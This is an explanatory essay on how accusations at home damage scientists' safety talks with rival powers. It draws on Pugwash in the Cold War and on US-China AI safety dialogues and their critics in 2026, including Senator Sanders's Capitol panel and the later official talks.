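# Domestic political costs of AI safety talks with a rival power's scientists

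## What scientists' safety talks are and how accusations at home damage them

In scientists' safety talks, researchers from rival states discuss how to keep a dangerous technology from causing a disaster that neither side wants. American and Soviet physicists held such talks about nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and American and Chinese researchers now hold them about artificial intelligence. Hardly any participant can commit a government to anything, so what they learn or propose matters only if someone with authority at home will listen to them. An accusation of disloyalty can therefore hurt them more than it hurts a diplomat, who has an official mandate to point to.

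### Official and unofficial talks

Practitioners sort such meetings into tracks. Track 1 means official talks between governments. Track 1.5 mixes private experts with officials who attend in a personal capacity. Track 2 brings together private experts who do not represent their governments. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) makes these distinctions, as does *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, a guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. NTI's example of Track 1.5 is the China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, where think-tank experts and retired officials met with serving officials and military officers. Two American policy institutes ran it in succession from 2004 to 2019. Talks can also change track. Those that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track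 2 and ended as Track 1.

A channel is an ongoing series of meetings or joint work between two countries' scientists, and counterparts are the scientists on the rival's side.

### Pugwash

The channel with the longest record, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, began with an accident. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific went badly wrong and showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, killing one of them. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the wartime Manhattan Project, analysed the fallout and took his findings to the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) recalled that Russell became increasingly agitated and began collecting signatures from eminent scientists. Russell read the Russell-Einstein Manifesto to the press in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories included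 Albert Einstein, who had signed it shortly before his death. The manifesto warned that thermonuclear war put the survival of the human species in doubt and called on scientists from both blocs to meet.

Russell planned the meeting for New Delhi in December 1956 but cancelled it because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Rotblat thought they would probably break up in disagreement, but they produced a joint statement, a public text issued in the name of participants from both sides. Twenty participants signed the Pugwash Conference's *Statement of International Meeting of Scientists at Pugwash, Canada, July 1957* (1957). The signers wrote that they had tried not to sharpen the differences between the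 blocs by, for instance, stressing technical points that one side would find unwelcome.

Before leaving, the group set up a Continuing Committee of five, three of them British, one American and one Soviet. As convener, the committee organised the meetings and chose the participants. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe attendance as strictly by invitation, often on a personal recommendation from someone already involved. The sessions were private, although the organisers usually published a statement of findings afterwards. The committee invited people as individuals who, in Rotblat's phrase, "represent no one but themselves".

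That last claim was truer of some participants than of others. Soviet delegates arrived with written instructions from the Communist Party. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that members of the American delegation at times kept in close contact with the White House, partly to show their counterparts that they were worth talking to. Privacy let people speak freely, but it also left outsiders who suspected the worst of a closed meeting with little way to check their suspicion.

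Later channels differed in format and subject. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces American and Chinese scientific cooperation to the political opening of the early 1970s and says nuclear work followed shortly after. For AI, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) lists the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track 2 channel, and the two governments' talks in Geneva. The government talks were due to resume in May 2026, according to *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*.

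| Channel | Dates | The two sides | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | Since 1957 | Western and Soviet-bloc scientists, with others from non-aligned states | Nuclear weapons and disarmament |
| US-China nuclear cooperation | From the 1970s | American and Chinese nuclear scientists | Nuclear science, power, safety and security |
| China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue | 2004–2019 | American and Chinese experts and officials | Nuclear strategy |
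| China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Nuclear Security | Since 2018 | American and Chinese experts | Security of nuclear materials and sites |
| IDAIS | Since 2023 | Western and Chinese AI scientists | Risks from advanced AI |
| Official AI dialogue | 2024, renewed 2026 | US and Chinese governments | Risks from AI |

### Why rivals' scientists talk at all

Some accidents harm countries other than the one that causes them, so a state may want its rival's dangerous technology to be safer. The 1957 Pugwash statement warned that even countries no bomb had hit would suffer from global fallout. The usual precedent for helping a rival with safety is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on these locks during the Cold War, and RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025)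 suggests that Washington may have similar reasons to want safer Chinese AI. The report also concludes that experts who had already dealt with each other made the later cooperation possible. If so, it can make sense to hold talks even in years when there is nothing to agree on.

Scientists can also try out ideas that governments cannot yet propose, because a government can dismiss a professor's proposal, while the other side will read an official's as policy. Jennifer Staats of USIP calls these "trial balloon" ideas, which participants can test and improve before they enter the official process. For example, at the second Pugwash conference, in Quebec in spring 1958, the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists hold unofficial talks on disarmament. The leader of the Soviet delegation, Alexander Topchiev, took the idea home, won the support of the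 scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme and of the minister responsible for it, and put the plan to Nikita Khrushchev in June. Lüscher (2020), in *Party, Peers, Publicity*, found the party leadership's favourable reply, dated 17 June 1958. The meeting did not take place that year, but a private American's suggestion had reached the top of the Soviet state within a few months, and it was revived with more success in 1960.

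Participants also learn about the other side. Jerome Wiesner, an electronics specialist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attended the 1960 Pugwash meeting in Moscow and reported directly to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with John F. Kennedy on a nuclear test ban. Wiesner then became Kennedy's science adviser. In a 1987 letter, he said his Soviet contacts had been very important to him in pursuing the ban, which the two governments concluded in 1963.

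Unofficial talks can also continue when official ones stop. In July 2026, American and Chinese specialists met near Beijing for a Track 2 dialogue on nuclear security, at a centre the two governments had opened together ten years earlier. NTI (2026), one of the hosts, acknowledged that strategic competition had by then derailed the official engagement.

Much of the testimony for these benefits comes from participants, who have reason to think well of the meetings. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) warn in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that the influence of Pugwash is hard to assess because it worked informally and many of the relevant records remain secret. USIP's practitioners agree that Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues work best when they have some connection to the formal policy process, through briefings, memos or participants who report back to their agencies.

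### Legitimacy cost, political cover and the four charges

A legitimacy cost is what a channel or its members lose at home because they deal with a rival. They may lose money, visas, security clearances, legal permission, reputation or access to officials. Political cover is the support or procedure that lets participants and politicians defend a channel when someone attacks it. Pugwash's American and British leaders built political cover by recruiting Western participants from both the left and the right, including people with ties to the establishment. Politicians can also defend a channel by pointing to another politician's dealings with the rival. When critics attacked Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 for bringing Chinese scientists to a discussion of AI in Washington, he answered that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists could sit down with scientists (Semafor,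 *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026).

Critics have made four main charges:

- Participants are dupes of propaganda. Senator Thomas Dodd's report of 1961 described the Pugwash meetings as "communist conclaves" and the Americans who went as unwitting tools of the Soviets.
- They leak secrets. RAND puts the worry mildly, as a risk that help with the safety of Chinese AI would also advance its capabilities.
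- They undercut their government's policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Responsible Statecraft quoted, accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI".
- They are puppets of their own government. Some of Pugwash's critics took its American group for an instrument of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

The first and last of these accusations contradict each other, yet American Pugwash faced both in the same years. Rubinson (2020), in *American Scientists in "Communist Conclaves"*, found that its members privately worried far more about the false CIA accusation than about the communist one, although the communist one was doing them more harm in Washington. Soviet hardliners reversed the American complaint and accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism. Critics can also call the rival power's scientists puppets. Fox News' *Bernie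 Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash* (2026) described the two Chinese scientists on Sanders's panel as officials linked to China's science ministry.

Rotblat conceded that the Soviet government tried to use Pugwash, but he concluded that it had failed. In 1960, for example, Topchiev formally asked the Continuing Committee to send delegates to a world disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed the request because he knew that attendance would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined. Afterwards Topchiev took him aside and thanked him for defeating the proposal. Rotblat's conclusion seems too generous, since Lüscher shows that the party had been using Pugwash in the Soviet press since 1957 as proof that eminent scientists endorsed its foreign policy. The party could do this without duping any Western participant, as long as the meetings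 took place and Soviet newspapers could write about them.

The strength of the leak charge depends on what participants discuss. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that the danger to national security varies with the area of cooperation, so neither a blanket accusation nor a blanket denial is worth much. The other two charges are awkward because they arise from things that make a channel useful. Participants who explore ideas their government has not adopted will sometimes conflict with its policy. USIP recommends participants with good connections to officials, but some people will see them as agents of those officials. An organiser can reduce these suspicions but would have to give up most of the value of the talks to remove them.

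### How a charge does harm

An accusation does nothing until somebody acts on it, and the person who acts is often not the person who made it.

Officials can most easily respond to accusations by no longer listening to the scientists, which requires no public decision. In Rubinson's account, accusations that Pugwash was a tool of Soviet propaganda encouraged President Lyndon Johnson to cut the connections between its scientists and the government, after which the scientists struggled to influence policy or even find out what it was. The accusations were probably only part of the cause, because Johnson's administration was cool towards scientists in general. Officials may also doubt the value of such talks without any scandal. In 1960 President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told the chair of US Pugwash that he was "not at all sure about the value of these conferences",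 and Rubinson doubts that this had anything to do with communism. According to an account from Carnegie Corporation, the New York foundation, some officials, especially in the Middle East, still regard Track 1.5 and Track 2 work as "unnecessary background noise", though there is far less suspicion of such work than in the past.

The sponsors who pay for a channel also have reputations to protect and may withdraw when it comes under attack. American Pugwash was always short of money, which made its other troubles worse, but there is little evidence that the accusations drove donors away. In the clearest break with a sponsor, it was Pugwash that cut ties with Eaton, after Americans came to see him as pro-Soviet.

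Consular officials can keep people out without giving a reason. In July 1958 the French scientist Michel Magat was due to speak at a radiation conference in Vermont, but American officials delayed his visa until it was too late to travel. Magat suspected a link to an earlier refusal in 1952 over what he called his "pacifist activities". He could not prove it, which is typical of visa cases, but he asked the American organiser of Pugwash whether it was proper to hold international conferences in the United States. Pugwash first met there in 1961 and did not return until 1970.

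Damage to careers and reputations spreads beyond the person attacked. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed the Manifesto and campaigned openly against nuclear weapons, was smeared in the press and in Congress as a communist sympathiser. A group of scientists in St. Louis who were warning the public about fallout stayed strictly neutral in politics to avoid the same treatment. Eric Burhop, a physicist who had helped organise the first conference, stepped back from Pugwash, fearing that his left-wing profile would harm it. Only 20% of Western scientists had answered Rotblat's first questionnaire about Pugwash, so he asked the British ones why. Of those who replied, 17.5% said they did not want to be involved in anything political, and 18% said they had mislaid the form. Nearly half of the British scientists were still in favour of Pugwash.

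Finally, a government can forbid the contact. In the early 1960s the State Department barred advisory board members of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was responsible for US arms control negotiations, from bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. The order excluded some of the people best placed to carry ideas from those contacts into government. A legislature can impose a similar ban by statute, which is harder to undo because a new official who favors the contact cannot simply withdraw the ban.

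### Channels that end and channels that fade

Some of these reactions, such as cutting off funding or legally barring one side from attending, can end the meetings outright, and everyone involved knows it. A loss of official attention is harder to notice, because the scientists can go on meeting, publishing statements and recruiting members while nobody in government reads their work. Pugwash grew while its American group was losing access. Some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference by 1967, and there were thirty national groups by 1971, so a sponsor who judged the channel by attendance would have thought it was thriving.

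A channel that is losing influence still has one advantage over one that has closed, because its members know each other and can regain their influence if the political mood changes. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse describe such a shift across the 1960s and 1970s, as governments on both sides that had considered Pugwash politically unreliable slowly came to value it as a line of communication.

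## US-China AI safety talks and the charges made against them

American and Chinese specialists discuss the dangers of AI through two main unofficial channels, and their governments have an official one. Critics made their loudest accusations of 2026 against an event outside all three channels, a 75-minute public panel that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted at the Capitol in April. A few months later, the Trump administration set up its own talks with Beijing on much the same subject, which drew far less criticism.

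### The unofficial channels

The older unofficial channel is a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run it since October 2019. Its members are mostly foreign-policy specialists and former officials, and they spend much of the dialogue on military uses of AI. In 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms so that each side would know what the other meant.

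IDAIS draws mainly on computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. Later meetings took place in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings, and participants usually issue a joint statement. None has taken place in the United States. This has spared the organisers the American visa problems that troubled Pugwash and made the meetings less visible to politicians in Washington.

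### The official AI dialogue

The official dialogue has started twice. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to it in California in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office, although the two leaders agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Restarting the dialogue took most of 2026.

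| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva |
| Mid-May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi discuss AI at a summit in Beijing |
| 20 September 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng meet in New York. Bessent announces that the two sides have established a dialogue and that Washington has proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents |
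| 25 September 2026 | After a summit in Washington, the White House announces a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami |

Accounts of the May summit differ. Trump confirmed on the flight home that AI guardrails had been on the agenda, according to The Next Web, but the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no explicit mention of technology issues in either government's summary (*What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*). The *South China Morning Post* reported in July that the two countries had agreed in Beijing to a new round of talks. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite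 trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe an idea that the leaders discussed but did not formalise. The leaders probably agreed in principle and wrote nothing down, which would explain why four months passed before anybody announced a dialogue.

The officials running the talks have also changed. In Geneva, White House and State Department officials led the American side, and the Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry described the New York session as the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Bessent and He are both economic officials. A scientist who got to know the Geneva delegations would therefore have to build new relationships, and would find AI safety discussed alongside tariffs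 and farm purchases.

Both governments have confirmed the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the Brookings talks, told Lim and Kok that the two sides would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. Sun thought they could do this without first trusting each other, since they only had to recognise that both were vulnerable. But the precedents are poor. When American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, officials in Washington could not reach their counterparts in Beijing.

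On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions followed nine days later. It is wider than the one Biden reached on nuclear weapons, and Bessent described it as covering any major military operation. The White House had promised another session of the dialogue by November. AsiaOne's detailed account of the Shenzhen summit, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention a separate session.

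### The Capitol panel of 29 April 2026

Sanders held his panel about two weeks before the Beijing summit, when it was still uncertain whether Trump would raise AI there. The four speakers were academics. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Xue Lan, a professor of science and technology policy at Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined by video from China. Anyone could watch the discussion live.

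Sanders asked whether leading scientists were exaggerating the danger. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, and Yao, the IDAIS convener, who has spoken of "existential risks". All four speakers thought the warnings were fair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Tegmark put the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI well above 20%. He said companies were trying to build systems that would outperform people at every job without knowing how to control them, and that American law regulated AI less than it regulated sandwiches. Krueger said the field was in "acute crisis" after three years of warnings that governments had mostly ignored.

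Zeng worried more about people misjudging the AI they already have. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, a transcript from a newsletter on Chinese affairs, shows him arguing that current AI processes information without understanding it, and that people who believe otherwise will let it make decisions it should not make. His institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a counterpart in human behaviour for each. He doubted that anyone could build provably safe AI, citing Gödel's and Turing's results on the limits of mathematical proof, and concluded that researchers should aim for the highest safety they could reach. He was more hopeful than Krueger about the long run and thought a very powerful AI might turn out altruistic if people first learned to treat other species better.

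Xue, a policy scholar, blamed the weak international response on uncertainty about the risks, slow regulation and the rivalry between the major AI powers. He called the idea of a US-China AI race an "inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" where the two countries would cooperate on safety standards and protocols. When Sanders asked how China regulates AI, Xue said officials issue provisional rules quickly, revise them later and reserve heavy punishment for clear dangers to the public. He admitted "weaknesses and problems here and there" but said the system balanced innovation and safety.

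Little of this could have helped a rival build better AI. The most specific research in the two guests' remarks was Zeng's own classification of threats, so any technical knowledge shared that evening went to the American side.

### What the critics objected to

Much of the criticism came before anybody had spoken. Fox News published its article ahead of the event, and Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, posted his objections two days before it, both in reaction to the guest list.

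Besides his remark about foreign nationals telling the United States how to regulate AI, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard". Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, found Sanders's fears overstated but said he respected them. He agreed that Americans should ask about child safety and lost jobs, but objected to having that discussion in partnership with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party". Harrigan asked why Sanders would give China a seat at the table while China was shutting American companies out. Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had moved to Singapore.

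The *Washington Post* went further in an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", which rejected the senator's whole approach to cooperation and pointed out that the two Chinese academics wanted to involve the United Nations. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, and Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, were also among the critics. Crawford's criticism should worry an organiser more than an editorial would, because his committee oversees the intelligence agencies and can issue subpoenas.

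The objection to the guests' state ties was partly right. Xue chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which China's science ministry supports, and he told the panel that he and Zeng had worked together on the committee's principles. Fox News was wrong to call them officials, since both work at research institutions and advise the government, but an adviser to a one-party state is not free to say anything he likes in front of a foreign legislature. Sanders introduced them only by their universities and institutes, and viewers learned of the committee later, when Xue mentioned it in passing. In the remarks that Pekingnology collected, nobody asked the two men about censorship or surveillance. A viewer who knew nothing about China could have come away with too favorable a view of its regulation.

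However, both guests agreed with Tegmark and Krueger, who do not advise Beijing, on the main point that advanced AI could escape human control. A Chinese professor's belief in that claim is no reason to doubt it. Critics had better grounds for suspicion when Xue talked about his own government's rules or the race between the two countries, because Beijing has an obvious interest in what Americans think about those subjects.

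### The data-centre moratorium

Fox News mixed these complaints with others unrelated to the guests. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed an immediate federal ban on building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed broader regulation. Sanders's office said the bill would "slow down the development of AI". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the idea "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said a freeze could mean "rationing access to digital services", and the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, argued that the bill rested on "well-worn anxieties".

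These critics were attacking a bill, and Warner did so a month before the panel. They would presumably have said the same if Sanders had invited only Americans. But when an article covers both the bill and the panel, each makes the other look worse, because readers see a senator who wants to slow American AI giving a platform to advisers of the country that would benefit. Tegmark and Krueger took on that association by accepting the invitation, whatever they thought of the moratorium. Scientists with a partisan host can choose what they say at the event, but they have no influence over the rest of the host's political programme.

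Sanders did not back down. He told Semafor that competition with China "does not mean that there should not be international cooperation" on making AI safe, and the day after the panel he wrote that he could not understand how anyone could ignore the warnings of leading scientists. His best-known answer, that scientists could meet if Trump and Xi could, addressed the charge that it was wrong to talk to the Chinese at all, but not Sobolik's point. People watching Trump meet Xi know that Xi speaks for the Chinese state, but people watching a panel of professors may need to be told how close some of them are to it.

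### How the administration's own talks fared

Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* described the panel as a break with both parties, which treated AI as a race against China. But within a week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was considering AI as a subject for the Beijing summit. On 11 May, Sanders welcomed the news and reminded readers of his panel's warnings. He also asked for much more than Trump was offering. He wanted top scientists to share technical information and agree on "AI redlines", and progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human and beyond human control.

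Bessent's position had changed considerably by the autumn. In mid-September he said that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). By November he was defending the exchange of testing methods, a more sensitive subject than any the panel had covered. The leak charge therefore applies to the official talks, if it applies at all.

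Yet most of the doubts that reporters recorded about the official talks concerned whether they would work. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, questioned whether the two sides would use the incident channel effectively, and he expected companies to keep competing as hard as before. Former American officials supported the talks in July, arguing that they would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Sanders could have used that argument for his panel, but he spoke instead of the survival of humanity.

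The difference arose partly because the administration had a mandate to negotiate, which no senator has, and a record of toughness on China. Bessent met He twelve days after three American agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of copying American models, and the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that promotes AI safety to conservatives, had told Axios in the spring that the government must talk to China "from a position of strength". Party loyalty must have mattered too, since Republicans who had attacked a socialist senator for inviting Chinese professors had little reason to attack their own president for inviting Xi. Because all these advantages were present in the same talks, it is hard to tell how much each one helped.

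### Britain's dispute over Bletchley Park

A British case suggests that a mandate and a friendly party are not enough. In 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China to the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. His foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed the invitation at a very bad time, in September, days after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. The researcher denied spying, and prosecutors dropped the case two years later.

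Sunak faced criticism from within his own party for inviting China. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom Beijing had sanctioned, objected to the invitation. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him shortly before the summit asking him to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Cleverly had already defended the government's position, saying Britain could not keep its public safe from the risks of AI if it left out one of the leading countries in the field. Sunak made the same case in a speech that October and acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded.

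Sunak kept the invitation but limited China's role. A Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke on the first day, and China signed the summit's declaration on AI risks along with the United States, the European Union and more than two dozen other countries. On the second day, a smaller group of like-minded governments met without China and agreed with leading companies on testing new models. Sunak could tell his critics that Beijing had heard the general discussion but had no part in the security arrangements. This would not have satisfied Truss, who objected to China being there at all, but it was a reasonable answer to anyone who worried mainly about secrets. Sanders could not make the same compromise, because his whole event was public and was meant to include China.

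### The letters about foreign influence

While Trump was preparing for more talks, House Republicans were asking his administration to look for Chinese influence over American AI policy. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, sent the first letter with two colleagues on 4 June 2026. They claimed "strong evidence" that foreign campaigns were partly responsible for local opposition to data centres, and asked the president's science advisers and the FBI director for a briefing. Portuondo (2026), in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, examined the reports behind the claim and found that they showed funding relationships, similar messages and a shared ideology, but did not establish direct coordination between any foreign government and any American campaign. Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for data centre moratoriums, called the accusations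 "disingenuous attacks" and said rising electricity bills were the real cause of the opposition.

Six more House Republicans wrote to the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, on 21 July. They asked the Justice Department to investigate "foreign-linked organizations, advocacy groups, or nonprofit entities" that may be breaking disclosure laws (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). One of these laws is the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the department. They wanted to know whether AI advocates were properly disclosing money connected to adversarial governments, whether groups that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register, and whether anyone was using non-profits to hide foreign influence on technology policy.

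The members' evidence came mainly from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank whose May report Guthrie had also used. The evidence concerned Chinese and Russian state media that oppose American data centres, and non-profits whose funding has foreign connections. The members also cited reports about Neville Roy Singham, a businessman living in China who has funded left-wing American groups, and a Fox News article about a grand jury investigation into that funding. They did not mention IDAIS, the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, the Sanders panel or any other meeting of scientists.

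The first source in the members' footnotes was an OpenAI report of 10 June, *PRC-Linked Influence Operations Are Targeting AI Debates in the US*. They cited it to support a worry that foreign-linked groups may be shaping AI debates "in ways that align with the strategic interests" of China. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published reports since 2024 on covert propagandists who use its models. It has a commercial interest in this debate because it needs data centres, though that does not make its findings wrong. Influence operations work by hiding who is speaking, but Xue and Zeng appeared under their own names on a senator's livestream. Proof that covert campaigns exist would therefore not show that the two were part of one, though it might well make people more willing to believe they were.

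### How far the suspicion could spread

Parts of the July letter are broad enough to include scientists' talks. The request about FARA registration covers only infrastructure and export controls, but the request about non-profits covers "American technology policy" in general. A non-profit that brings American and Chinese scientists together and publishes recommendations on AI would fit that description if someone alleged foreign funding or direction.

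Some of the same people are also involved. Five weeks before Guthrie sent his letter, Fox News quoted his essay against Chinese-style AI governance in its article on the panel. Sanders links the two subjects more closely, because he hosted the panel and is the best-known sponsor of a moratorium. If similar messages are grounds for suspicion, then Zeng's view that the world should not build superintelligence until it can do so safely would be suspect, because an American pause would give Chinese companies time to catch up. The views of many American researchers who have never spoken to a Chinese official would be suspect for the same reason.

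The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) applies to someone who acts at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control. Agreeing with a foreign government is not enough. The act also exempts purely academic and scientific work, although a participant who goes on to lobby Congress can lose that exemption. A private workshop on how to test AI models therefore carries much less legal risk than a campaign that cites the workshop's conclusions to argue for legislation.

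The president's attitude also matters, at least for now. On the day of Guthrie's letter, a reporter asked Trump whether he worried that China was funding the movement against data centres. He said he did not, mentioned his good meeting with China, and added, "They do things to us, and we do things to them." His attitude gives some political cover to anyone who deals with Chinese scientists, but that cover depends on the meetings continuing to go well.

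Suspicion would most easily reach a scientists' channel through an organisation involved in both dialogue and campaigning. Suppose a foundation pays for a US-China dialogue and also funds a group that campaigns against data centres. Even if nobody had accused the dialogue of anything, investigators looking into the campaign would ask for the foundation's records, which would include the dialogue and the names of its Chinese participants.

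No investigation of a US-China AI dialogue has come to light in connection with the two letters. Neither Portuondo's account of the first letter nor the text of the second mentions one, and the Singham inquiry concerns the funding of political groups. This is limited reassurance, because grand juries work in secret and the Justice Department can examine an organisation for months before its staff hear about it.

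## Choosing who pays

An organiser has to find a sponsor before inviting anybody, and the choice is hard to undo. Critics can look up a grant years after a meeting, and people who know a donor's opinions tend to assume that the scientists he funds share them. The Pugwash scientists had this problem with Cyrus Eaton, who paid for their first conference. Three years later, the Americans in the group publicly disowned him.

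### Cyrus Eaton's money

Eaton was a Canadian-born industrialist in Cleveland, Ohio, with interests in coal, steel and railways. In July 1955, days after Russell published the manifesto, Eaton offered to pay for the conference it called for if the scientists met in his home village of Pugwash. The Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis made a similar offer for Monte Carlo. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020) reports that Russell's group turned both down because they hoped for sponsors who set no conditions. They went back to Eaton when the New Delhi plan failed, and insisted that he keep the scientists' conference separate from his other activities.

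Eaton alone paid for the first two conferences, at Pugwash in 1957 and at Lac Beauport, Quebec, in spring 1958. Austrian public money made possible the third, in Kitzbühel and Vienna that September, but the Americans had to raise their own fares. About a dozen donors gave a total of $24,000. Eaton gave $10,000 of it, and nobody else gave more than $5,000.

His staff were almost as valuable as his money. Betty Royon, his personal assistant, ran the conference office, and her team worked through the night so that participants could read a record of each day's discussion the next morning. At Lac Beauport they processed nearly 1,000 pages. The office also compiled the official proceedings and sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists.

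Eaton took a public role. He held other meetings at Pugwash, on subjects such as education and the Middle East, and called them Pugwash conferences too. In 1958 he wrote to Khrushchev and publicised the friendly reply within days, adding remarks about the Lac Beauport meeting, although the scientists had decided to publish nothing from it. That September he visited Khrushchev in Moscow and went straight on to the conference in Austria, where he insisted on giving one of the closing speeches. In May 1960, after Khrushchev had wrecked a summit with the Western powers in Paris, the two men talked for twenty minutes in front of press cameras at the airport. The Soviet government awarded Eaton the Lenin Peace Prize that year. He accepted it at Pugwash before a crowd of about 5,000, and a Soviet member of the scientists' Continuing Committee gave a speech.

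None of this did Eaton much harm. When he compared the FBI to the Gestapo on television in 1958, the House Committee on Un-American Activities announced that it would summon him but never did. Most newspapers took his side. He was rich and needed little from Washington, but the American scientists needed officials to trust them, and they resented press reports that made them look like "Eaton's puppets".

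The scientists set the agenda and chose the participants, and when Eaton asked them to endorse Khrushchev's disarmament proposals in 1959, they refused. But Eaton was using the conferences to promote his own foreign policy, as his critics said, and the scientists put up with it for three years because they needed the money.

### The break of 1960

In June 1960 the Continuing Committee discussed Eaton throughout a three-day meeting. Its members believed he was putting off American foundations, which disliked his politics and assumed he was already paying for everything. They also feared his influence with newspapers and officials, and the British physicist Cecil Powell advised against "any formal break". The committee began instead with Eaton's staff, and decided to replace Royon as conference secretary with Vladimir Pavlichenko, the Soviet delegation's translator. Few American newspaper readers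 had heard of Pavlichenko, so the change may have made Pugwash look less pro-Soviet, but it put someone who worked for the KGB in charge of the paperwork.

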